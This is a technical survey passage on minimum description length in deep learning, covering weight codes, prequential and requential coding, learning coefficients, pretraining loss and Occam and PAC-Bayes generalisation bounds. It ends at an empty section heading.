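Hinton and van Camp's exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer. In 2011 Alex Graves approximated the expected loss and its derivatives, which extended noisy weights to much larger networks. Later researchers used the same reparameterisation as in the VAE. These methods have been useful for removing unnecessary weights and rounding the rest, but *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) observes that they have not reliably improved generalisation.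 *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes that networks with distributions over weights generally still perform worse than standard ones, because learning a distribution takes more computation.

Shaw and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble lay in the codes. A code for weights may be unable to express some regularities briefly, and training with it then gives the network no reason to use them. They therefore looked for a universal two-part code, meaning one whose shortest description of any data set is at most a constant longer than the shortest under any other two-part code. (This is a stronger property than universality for a single family of models.) Up to a constant, its length for labels Y given inputs X is

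minimum over f of [K(f) − log2 p(Y | X, f)]

Here f is any computable rule that assigns probabilities to labels, and K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. No finite network can represent every such rule, but Shaw and colleagues proved that a series of codes for ever larger Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, approaches this limit. The proof constructs the codes as follows.

1. A compiler called ALTA converts a symbolic program into Transformer weights. Shaw and colleagues use it to make a Transformer imitate a universal Turing machine.
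2. Extra tokens in front of the input hold the program z that this machine runs.
3. The prior gives the weights that represent z a probability of 2^(−|z|), where |z| is the length of z in bits. It gives no probability to weights that do not represent a program.
4. Adding layers lets the machine run for more steps, and adding tokens gives it more memory.

The network's description length is then the length of the program. But this code is useless for ordinary training, because almost every setting of the weights has an infinite description length.

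To get a trainable version, Shaw and colleagues returned to noisy weights and an adaptive mixture of Gaussians. They proved that this objective can have the same guarantee if all layers share their weights and suitable groups of weights share a prior. The proof depends on the mixture. Suppose the sign of a weight represents one bit of the program. If the prior has two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, sending the weight takes exactly 1 bit. With a single bell curve centred on 0, sending it with the right sign 99.9% of the time takes at least 1.7 bits, and greater reliability takes more. Weights for unused parts of the program can follow the prior, so they take no bits.

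Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. The additive constant becomes negligible only for sufficiently complex data. More importantly, the guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach.

They tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. For comparison, they used ALTA to build a network that reads one digit per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1. All three networks in the table classified every training string correctly.

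| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for weights | Bits for training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Labels only | Not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Weights and labels | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Weights and labels | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The hand-built network scores far better on the objective and is also the only one that generalises. Training from random weights ended with a description about 3,000 times as long. A plain list of the labels would take at most 100,000 bits, so the trained network did not compress them. Replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent gave an accuracy of 49.6%, no better than guessing.

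Shaw and colleagues showed what may go wrong in a smaller experiment, where they trained a two-layer network to copy four binary digits. A hand-built solution took 99 bits, while the best solution trained from random weights took 337. The mixture prior had merged into a single broad peak, so it no longer gave a short code to a few repeated values. When they counted the full description length of the weights throughout training, the weights ended up with only 3 bits of information, and accuracy was 54%.

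This failure resembles the one in the peptide experiment but has a different cause. In 1993 the useless network had the shortest description anyone had found. Here the useless network's description took about 2,640 bits, so the objective ranked the two solutions correctly, but the optimiser converged to the wrong one. Shaw and colleagues did not try every way of setting the initial weights and priors, so a better procedure may exist.

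### Searching without gradients

One alternative is to train without gradient descent. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used a two-part code that lists a network's units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10 and has a short code, whereas 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and has a long one. Weight decay would favour 0.02234 because it is smaller, even though a small weight with many digits can store a lot of memorised data.

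This code length jumps as a weight changes, so it has no useful derivative. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. For each language, they put a network known to be correct into the starting population and checked whether the search kept it. They compared MDL with an L1 penalty (on the absolute values of the weights), an L2 penalty (on their squares), and no penalty except a cap on network size. The last four columns show how far the selected network's test loss was above the lowest possible value.

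| Language | Correct network (bits) | Network selected by MDL (bits) | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, then n b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of brackets | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested additions | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
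| Simple English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The negative value is possible because the test set is finite. MDL came closest to the optimum on every language, and other objectives often replaced a correct network with one that overfitted. In a separate test with gradient descent, L1 and L2 penalties also moved correct networks away from the solution, but that test used a single, untuned penalty strength, so it doesn't rule out that other strengths could work. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had found the same pattern for one simple language, where the correct solution was an optimum of the MDL objective but not of the usual objectives, even with early stopping or dropout.

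But MDL did not always keep a perfect solution either. For the two kinds of brackets, the correct network and the training data together took 2,701 bits. The selected network predicted slightly worse but reduced the total to 2,457 bits. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, the search found a correct network with a total of 2,612 bits, which was still more than the flawed network's total. For simple English, the selected network assigned zero probability to a symbol that could occur. With a limited sample, an approximation can have a shorter description than any correct network the search finds.

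Starting from a correct network also avoids the problem that Shaw and colleagues could not solve. Genetic search can sometimes solve it. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) used genetic search to find networks close to the true distribution from small training sets, and Abudy and colleagues took some of their correct networks from that work. However, each of their searches ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks take less than 1,000 bits to describe.

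### Compressing one puzzle at a time

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, kept gradient descent and put most of the prior knowledge into the architecture. Their system, CompressARC, solves puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must produce a missing output grid. CompressARC starts with random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It looks for a short description of the known grids, and its answer is what the decoder then outputs for the missing grid.

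CompressARC's objective is the free energy of a VAE with a hidden code z and a single training item, the known grids of the puzzle. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. A conventional network trained on the same data solved 0.75%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the work won third place in the competition's paper awards. Systems with extensive pretraining do much better. OpenAI's o3, for example, had scored 87.5% on a different set of the benchmark's puzzles.

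The objective does not count the network's 76,000 weights, which could in principle store a whole puzzle. The architecture makes this difficult because it treats all colours, rotations and reflections alike, so anything that distinguishes red from blue or left from right has to come from z, where it adds to the description length. Liao and Gu designed these features using the benchmark's training puzzles, and the conventional network lacked them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the success is due to minimising description length and how much to the architecture.

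In one puzzle, CompressARC had to colour boxes according to their position in a grid. During training, 14 of the 18 parts of z lost all their information. The other four stored the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is nearly the rule a person would state. In some repeat runs, one of those four parts also lost its information, and CompressARC typically did not find the correct answer after that.

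## Do networks with more parameters than data points compress their data?

Image classifiers often have several weights for every training image, which is more than enough to memorise all the labels. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, can reach 100% accuracy on training images with random labels. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so these networks had learned nothing that could help with new images. Yet networks of the same kind generalise well when they train on the true labels, so their capacity to memorise can't determine how well they predict.

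MDL turns this puzzle into a calculation. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has 50,000, both in ten classes. Without a model, each label takes log2 10, or 3.32 bits, to send, which comes to 199 kilobits for MNIST and 166 for CIFAR-10. A network compresses the labels only if the labels and the network together take fewer bits than this. Sending the weights directly takes far too many bits, because a million weights at the usual 32 bits each take 32,000 kilobits, almost 200 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels.

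### Sending the labels without the weights

Blier and Ollivier (2018) showed in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that large networks do compress their labels. They used a prequential code, which encodes each item with a model trained only on earlier items. Retraining a network after every label would take 60,000 training runs for MNIST, so they retrained only after each block of labels.

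1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure with a stopping rule, and a seed for the random numbers that training uses.
2. The sender transmits the first few labels at 3.32 bits each.
3. Both train a network on all the labels transmitted so far. Because they use the same seed, they get identical weights.
4. The sender encodes the next block of labels using this network's probabilities.
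5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

The network that encodes the end of a block is slightly out of date, which usually makes the description a little longer, but the receiver can still decode it.

The table compares this code with several others. The second and fourth columns give the length in kilobits, and the other columns give accuracy on separate test images.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
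|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned and rounded weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The lengths marked "over" count only the weights. This matters most for the random subspace method, which trains a network along a few randomly chosen directions, so the sender transmits only 290 numbers for MNIST. If the network misclassifies a tenth of the 60,000 training images, identifying them could take another 28 kilobits.

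The variational code, which is the noisy-weight method of Hinton and van Camp, does compress the labels, but the networks with the shortest variational codes were small and predicted rather poorly. (For this code, the paper's text gives 24.1 kilobits on MNIST and accuracies of 95.5% and 61.6%, slightly different from the figures in its table.) The prequential code compresses the labels using large networks that are also accurate, taking an average of 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, whereas the variational code alone would make the networks that predict best seem unable to compress their data.

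### Random labels do not compress

Blier and Ollivier also tested random labels, using a network with three hidden layers of 200 units. It has about 240,000 parameters, or four for every MNIST image, and ordinary training can make it fit random labels. They instead trained it to minimise the variational description length. With random labels, the description length settled at that of the plain list, and the weights held no information. The description of the true labels was shorter than the plain list, and about half of it was information in the weights.

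No other code could have done appreciably better, because random labels are incompressible. A network that has memorised the labels can reproduce them without further bits, so its weights must contain all 199 kilobits.

This control used the variational code. A prequential code would not compress random labels on average, because memorising the earlier labels does not help a network predict the next one. Each label would take at least 3.32 bits on average, the same as in a plain list, and more if the network is overconfident. For example, a network that gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others would need an average of 6.0 bits per label.

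### Why the prequential code is shorter

The variational code has to specify a region of weight space under a prior chosen before training, which takes up a large part of the message. With the prequential code, the receiver obtains the weights by training on the labels already received. The extra bits come instead from the network's poor predictions when it has seen few labels.

Blier and Ollivier subtract the final network's loss on the labels from the prequential code length of the same labels, and interpret the difference as the information that the weights contain about the labels. On MNIST this difference is at most 4.1 kilobits, although the weights take thousands of kilobits to store. The rest of the information in the weights comes from the random starting values, the images and the training procedure, all of which the receiver already has.

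They could not fully explain why the variational code produces such long codelengths when it is trained to minimise them. For simple model families, the standard codes have nearly the same length. The optimiser may have stopped short of the best solution, or independent noise in each weight may approximate the posterior too crudely. Even the exact Bayesian mixture may give a longer code than the prequential one. They thought the choice of prior was an unlikely cause because several priors gave similar results.

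The prequential figures leave out the length of the agreed training program. A program of 1,000 characters would take 8 kilobits at 8 bits per character. That is about twice the compressed length of the MNIST labels, but the total would still be far below the 199 kilobits the labels take uncompressed. The program also contains prior knowledge about images. The best CIFAR-10 result relied on data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, and on batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network. Adding these two techniques to the same architecture shortened the code, although the number of weights stayed similar. The code length therefore depends on both the network and its training method.

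In the NeurIPS reviews of *The Description Length of Deep Learning models* (2018), one reviewer objected that the paper had no theory connecting a short description to generalisation and used only two data sets. The criticism about data sets is fair, but the prequential code partly provides the missing connection, because every block tests the network on labels it has not seen. Extending this to data that arrive after the last block requires further assumptions.

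### Better ways to compute it

On CIFAR-10, the best network needed fewer than the plain list's 3.32 bits per label after about 1,000 labels, but its total code length stayed above the list's until about 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this early excess by switching between models, as van Erven and colleagues had done for text. Switching shortened the code even when the models were copies of one network stopped at different points in training.

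Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, replaced repeated retraining with a single network that learns continuously. The network predicts each small batch of labels before training on it, and keeps revisiting earlier examples to avoid forgetting them. They read these examples from several positions in the stored data, each moving forward in order and occasionally jumping back to the start. If the probability of a jump is 1/t after t examples, the network revisits all earlier examples about equally often without holding them in memory.

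They also corrected overconfidence with one extra parameter, which makes all the network's probabilities more or less extreme. After scoring each batch, they adjusted this parameter and then trained the weights on the batch. For a given amount of computation, the continuous method generally gave the shortest descriptions across five image data sets, except on CIFAR-100 when they allowed a lot of computation. The new descriptions were much shorter than those Blier and Ollivier had reported, so the earlier lengths are upper limits that depended partly on how much computation went into finding them.

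Bornschein and colleagues also showed that networks with similar test accuracy can have different description lengths. They overlaid three MNIST digits as the red, green and blue parts of one image, and used the red digit as the label. One network received only the red part, another red and green, and a third all three. After training on 100,000 examples, the three performed almost equally well on held-out images, but the red-only network had a description length about 300 nats, or 430 bits, shorter than the others. Most of this difference arose during the first 2,000 examples, before the other networks learned to ignore the irrelevant digits.

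### The learning coefficient

At ½ log2 n bits per parameter, the network with 240,000 parameters would need about 1,900 kilobits for its weights alone, nearly ten times as many as the MNIST labels. This formula assumes a regular model, in which every change to the parameters changes the predictions and a single setting fits best. In a neural network, many settings of the weights give the same predictions, so the sender doesn't need to distinguish between them.

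A network with two weights shows the effect. Its output is ab times its input, with a and b both between −1 and 1. If the correct output is always 0, the loss rises in proportion to (ab)², and a setting of the weights is good enough if (ab)² is below some tolerance ε. The regular model used for comparison has a loss that rises in proportion to a² + b². The table gives the share of all settings that are good enough, and −log2 of that share, which is the number of bits needed to single out those settings.

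| Tolerance ε | Share for (ab)² | Bits | Share for a² + b² | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 1.6 | 0.8% | 7.0 |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 4.2 | 0.008% | 13.6 |

Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold adds 2.6 bits for the network but 6.6 for the regular model. In the network, a can take any value if b is close enough to 0, and vice versa, so the good settings form a cross instead of a small disc.

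Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, describes how fast the volume of good settings shrinks:

volume(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−ln ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number that determines the logarithmic correction, and c is a constant. In a regular model with k parameters, the good settings fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in every direction, so λ is k/2 and m is 1. The regular model in the table therefore has λ = 1, while the network has λ = ½ and m = 2.

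Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used this volume to construct a two-part code. They choose a finite list of distributions such that every distribution the network can represent has a KL divergence of at most ε from one on the list. The codeword for a listed distribution has a length of −log2 of the share of weight settings that come within ε of it. A distribution that many settings produce therefore has a short codeword. Making ε proportional to 1/n keeps the extra bits for n data points roughly constant, while the codeword grows with n at a rate set by λ. Compared with a sender who knew the true distribution, the extra code length, or redundancy, is

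λ log2 n − (m − 1) log2 log n + a bounded term

For a regular model, the penalty λ log2 n equals (k/2) log2 n. For a singular model, λ can be much smaller than k/2, so counting parameters can greatly overestimate the description length. As a very rough guide, if all 4.1 kilobits of the prequential code for MNIST were a penalty of λ log2 n, λ would be about 260, and the labels would have determined the equivalent of about 520 parameters in a regular model.

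The coefficient λ also determines how much worse a Bayesian mixture predicts than the true distribution. Watanabe showed that a mixture fitted to n data points loses about λ/n nats more on the next one. Adding up these extra losses over the first n points gives λ ln n nats, the leading term of the redundancy.

Different solutions within one network can have different local learning coefficients, and which solution gives the shorter description depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss 0.01 nats lower per data point. The first gives the shorter description up to about 43,000 data points, and the second does after that.

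The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The data points must be independent, the network must be able to represent their true distribution exactly, and every outcome must have at least some minimum probability. The loss must also be analytic (a strong form of smoothness) on a bounded set of weights. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, although one can treat whole chunks of text as the data points. The theorem establishes only that a code with this redundancy exists when n is large, not that gradient descent finds a solution with a small λ.

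### Tests on language models

If the volume of good settings is large, rounding the weights coarsely should increase the loss only slightly. Urdshals and colleagues derive, less formally, that each weight needs about (λ/k) log2(1/ε) bits, where ε is now the tolerated increase in loss. They tested this on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training.

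For each saved copy, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ by moving the weights at random near their trained values, with a bias towards low loss, and measuring how much the average loss rose. In a regular model, each parameter contributes ½ to this estimate, for the same reason that a gas molecule has an average energy of ½kT for each direction of movement. Directions in weight space that do not affect the loss contribute nothing.

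The precision a model needed rose linearly with the estimated λ over much of training. R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was at least 0.98 for every model shown, but the fits leave out some copies where the relation was not linear. A second test replaced some of the weight matrices with products of smaller matrices. The share of parameters a model had to keep mostly rose with λ too, but for the largest model it levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads, which are components of a Transformer, gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

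The straight lines are weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests. In most of the models, the estimated λ rises steadily during training, so anything else that rises steadily would correlate with it. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting precision against training time gives similar curves. The estimates are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and they change with the settings of the estimation method. Taken literally, the formula gives the largest model less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but rounding every weight to one of two values takes 1 bit per weight. The experiments support using λ to compare stages in the training of one model, but they do not yet provide an absolute description length.

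### Pretraining loss as a code length

Developers who pretrain a language model get a prequential code length with almost no extra computation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The training program calculates the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the weights. If every text appears once, each loss is a code length under a model that has not yet trained on that text. The losses from the whole pass add up to the number of bits needed to send the collection to a receiver who has the same training program and starting weights. Losses from a second pass do not count, because the receiver already has the text.

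Developers usually report a different quantity, the loss of the finished model on held-out text. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the process behind modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large dataset. He proposes loss as a common measure for developers to use in safety standards. OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) equates log-perplexity with average cross-entropy loss in natural logarithms, so the figures are code lengths in nats per token.

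The test text came from OpenAI's own code base. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token (1.43 bits), GPT-4 about 0.91 (1.31 bits), and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76 (1.10 bits). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

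The cause of the acceleration is less certain. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the benefits of two years of ordinary research arrived at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out set is small, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. That change would matter because the figures are code lengths per token. If one model divides a file into 300 tokens at 0.91 nats each and another divides it into 270 at 1.01, both need about 273 nats for the file, although the second appears to predict worse. Measuring bits per character would avoid the problem.

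Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

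Held-out loss is an incomplete description length because it assumes that the receiver already has the trained model. For a code base of 10 million tokens, reducing the loss by 0.156 nats per token saves about 2.3 million bits, whereas sending a billion weights at 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits. Testing on unseen text prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the test, but it does not measure how much information the model had to absorb first. Suppose two models train on the same trillion tokens and reach the same held-out loss, but one learns more slowly and averages 0.1 nats more per token during training. The slower model's prequential description of the training text is 144 billion bits longer.

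## Does a short description guarantee accuracy on new data?

A model that fits its training data and has a short description will, with high probability, also do well on new data from the same source. The proof takes only a few lines, and it shows how short the description has to be.

### The Occam bound

Suppose a classifier h gets a fraction R̂(h) of its n training examples wrong, and would get a fraction R(h) of all examples from the same source wrong. If someone chose h before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleadingly good result:

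P(R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

With 50,000 examples, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than about 0.5 percentage points.

But training picks the model after seeing the data, and among a great many models some will fit well by luck. We therefore divide the acceptable chance of failure, δ, among all the models in advance. Model h gets the share δ × 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of its codeword in a prefix code. By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to the model's share and solving for ε gives the Occam bound:

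R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The chance that at least one model exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the models' separate chances (the union bound). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the models stay within their limits, including the one that training selects.

A model with no training errors has a tighter limit. If its true error is above ε, it classifies all n examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to the model's share of δ gives

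R(h) ≤ 1 − (δ × 2^(−L(h)))^(1/n)

which is close to 1 − 2^(−L(h)/n) for long descriptions. The table gives both limits for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

| Description length | Points added to the training error | Highest error with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 bits | 8.3 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 bits | 26.3 | 13.0% |
| 100,000 bits | 83.3 | 75.0% |

A network that stores the label of every training image, with ten equally common classes, has a description of log2 10 bits per image. The limit on its error rate is therefore 1 − 1/10, or 90%, the same as for random guessing. Apart from the small effect of δ, a model with no training errors has a limit below the error rate of guessing if and only if its description is shorter than a plain list of the labels.

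### Conditions for the guarantee

As with any claim based on compression, the user must fix the code before seeing the data. If we gave a one-bit codeword to a network after it had memorised 50,000 labels, the formula would bound its error at 0.6%, although the network might do no better than guessing on new images. We also can't simply use Blier and Ollivier's prequential code lengths as L(h), because their receiver needs the training images to rebuild the network, so the network's code depends on the data.

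New examples must also come from the same distribution as the training examples. A guarantee for photographs taken by day does not cover photographs taken at night. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the examples to be independent, so 50,000 frames from one video provide much less evidence than 50,000 separate photographs.

The bound holds even if none of the models is true, although MDL can then select a poor one. A model with a long description gets no guarantee, but it may still predict well, and a different code might describe it in far fewer bits.

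### PAC-Bayes bounds and free energy

The Occam bound includes every bit needed to specify one exact model, even if many similar models would do equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this excess because they apply to a distribution Q over models, from which the user draws a model at random for each prediction. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses the bits-back argument to explain the step from the Occam bound to PAC-Bayes bounds. If 1,024 equally good models each have a 1,000-bit codeword, choosing among them at random recovers 10 bits, so the net description length is 990 bits.

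In general, the net length is the KL divergence of Q from a prior P that is fixed before the data. With the divergence in nats, David McAllester's bound from 1999 is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected true error ≤ expected training error + √((D(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

If Q puts all its probability on one model h, D(Q‖P) is L(h) ln 2, and the resulting bound is nearly the same as the Occam bound.

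Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a tighter version. For a given positive number λ, their bound depends on Q only through

J(Q) = λ × expected training error + D(Q‖P)

and it increases with J, so the best Q is the one that minimises J. Writing out the divergence gives

J(Q) = sum over h of Q(h) × [λR̂(h) − ln P(h)] − H(Q)

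This is a free energy at temperature 1. The states are now models instead of hidden codes, and the energy of model h is λR̂(h) − ln P(h). By the same argument as for the autoencoder, the minimum is a Boltzmann distribution:

Q(h) = P(h) e^(−λR̂(h)) / Z

Z = sum over h of P(h) e^(−λR̂(h))

The lowest value of J is −ln Z. Each training error adds λ/n nats to a model's energy. At λ = n, one extra error lowers a model's probability as much as adding 1.44 bits to its codeword. A larger λ concentrates Q on the models that fit best, and a smaller λ keeps it close to the prior. The bound holds for all values of λ at once, so the user can choose the best one after seeing the data.

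If we replace the error rate with the average log loss in nats and set λ = n, then λR̂(h) is the code length of the labels, Q is the Bayesian posterior, and J is the description length that Hinton and van Camp minimised with noisy weights. But this bound requires a loss between 0 and 1, and log loss has no upper limit, so minimising a description length is closely related, but not identical, to minimising a guaranteed error rate.

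### Early bounds for image classifiers

For a long time, bounds for neural networks were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error rate of 100%. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first useful bound for a deep network, which put the error on a two-class version of MNIST at no more than 16.1%.

Lotfi and colleagues improved on such results by compressing networks much further. They trained each network along a small number of random directions in weight space and rounded the resulting numbers to a few levels, which they adjusted during training. They then encoded the rounded numbers with arithmetic coding. The description also included the settings they had chosen by trial, such as the number of directions. Their best network for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits.

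The table gives the guaranteed error rates at 95% confidence. The last two columns use priors based on other data or on part of the training set.

| Data set | Random guessing | Previous best | Lotfi and colleagues | Network pretrained on another data set | Prior from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
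| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The best-looking figures, in the last column, are the least useful for explaining generalisation. Lotfi and colleagues obtained them by training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on that network, and calculating the bound on the rest. Nearly all the learning happened before the bound applied, and the KL divergence was close to zero. As they point out, this is little more than testing a finished network on held-out data. The bounds for pretrained networks have a similar limitation, since they cover only what the network learned from the second data set.

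With the original priors, the bounds changed sensibly with the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the guaranteed error was 100% for every number of directions, because either the network could not fit the labels or its description was longer than the data. Convolutional networks had shorter descriptions than fully connected ones of the same size on ordinary images, but lost this advantage when the pixels were shuffled. However, the bounds guaranteed lower error for networks with fewer parameters, whereas larger networks usually predict better. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that better compression might reverse the bounds' ranking.

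### Requential coding

The code introduced in *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) did reverse it. The paper starts from a weakness of the prequential code, whose message also describes the trained model but specifies every word of the training text, including unpredictable detail that the model never learns. Subtracting the final model's loss from the message's length, as Blier and Ollivier did, gives only an estimate, because no receiver could rebuild the model from a message of the reduced length.

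Requential coding instead describes a model trained on text that the model itself generated. It uses two networks: a student, which the message describes, and a teacher, which only the sender has.

1. The sender and receiver start with identical students and the same random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Both sides can produce the same list.
3. The sender picks a candidate in such a way that the chosen batch follows the teacher's distribution, and transmits its number.
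4. Both sides train their students on that batch, and the process repeats.

Meanwhile the teacher usually trains on real data. The third step uses relative entropy coding. If Q_t and P_t are the distributions of the teacher and the student over whole batches at step t, the expected length of the message is at most

sum over t of [D(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log2(1 + D(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21] bits

With large batches the first term dominates, so the message is long only to the extent that the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. If the predictions match, any candidate can be used, however unpredictable the text is.

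Nobody could send such a message in practice, because the sender would have to search through about 2^D candidates for each batch. But a generalisation bound only requires that the code exists. To calculate the code's length, Qiu and colleagues sampled batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. For models with 100 million parameters, the code needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code.

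Tokens in a text are not independent, so the bound for language models has a different form. With high probability,

expected loss ≤ training loss + c ln V + (s + √2)√c

Here V is the number of possible tokens, and c is approximately the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The term s depends on how much the losses vary and is never negative. The bound applies to a slightly smoothed version of the model, which never gives any token a probability near zero. It is narrower than the Occam bound because it limits the average loss if each token were redrawn after the same preceding text, which is not quite the loss on new documents.

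Qiu and colleagues applied it to models that read OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, one character at a time. With 2 billion training tokens, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Guessing evenly among the 96 possible characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats.

Requential coding's advantage over compressing the weights directly is clearest when the training data grow along with the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for efficient training, storing each weight in 4 bits gives c = 0.139 at any model size, and the last two terms then add at least 1.16 nats. With requential coding, they add only 0.26 nats for the largest model, so its description takes at most about half a bit per parameter.

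At this ratio of data to parameters, total code length increases with model size, but more slowly than the number of parameters. Excluding the smallest models, Qiu and colleagues found that code length per parameter fell as a power of the parameter count. If this continued indefinitely, the guaranteed upper bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss would shrink to zero, but that is an extrapolation from models with at most about a billion parameters.

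Larger models had shorter total descriptions than smaller models that reached the same loss. They learn more from each token, so they need fewer corrections from the teacher. Combining the predictions of up to eight models had a similar effect. Part of the larger models' advantage may come from the extra computation they use to decode the message. Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might compress further if a larger model helped to encode their data.

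The code also grew when a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the description length rose faster than the loss fell, so the guarantee was best after about one pass. The code never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets something it learned. The guarantee applies only to the student, not to the teacher.

### Guarantees for fine-tuned models

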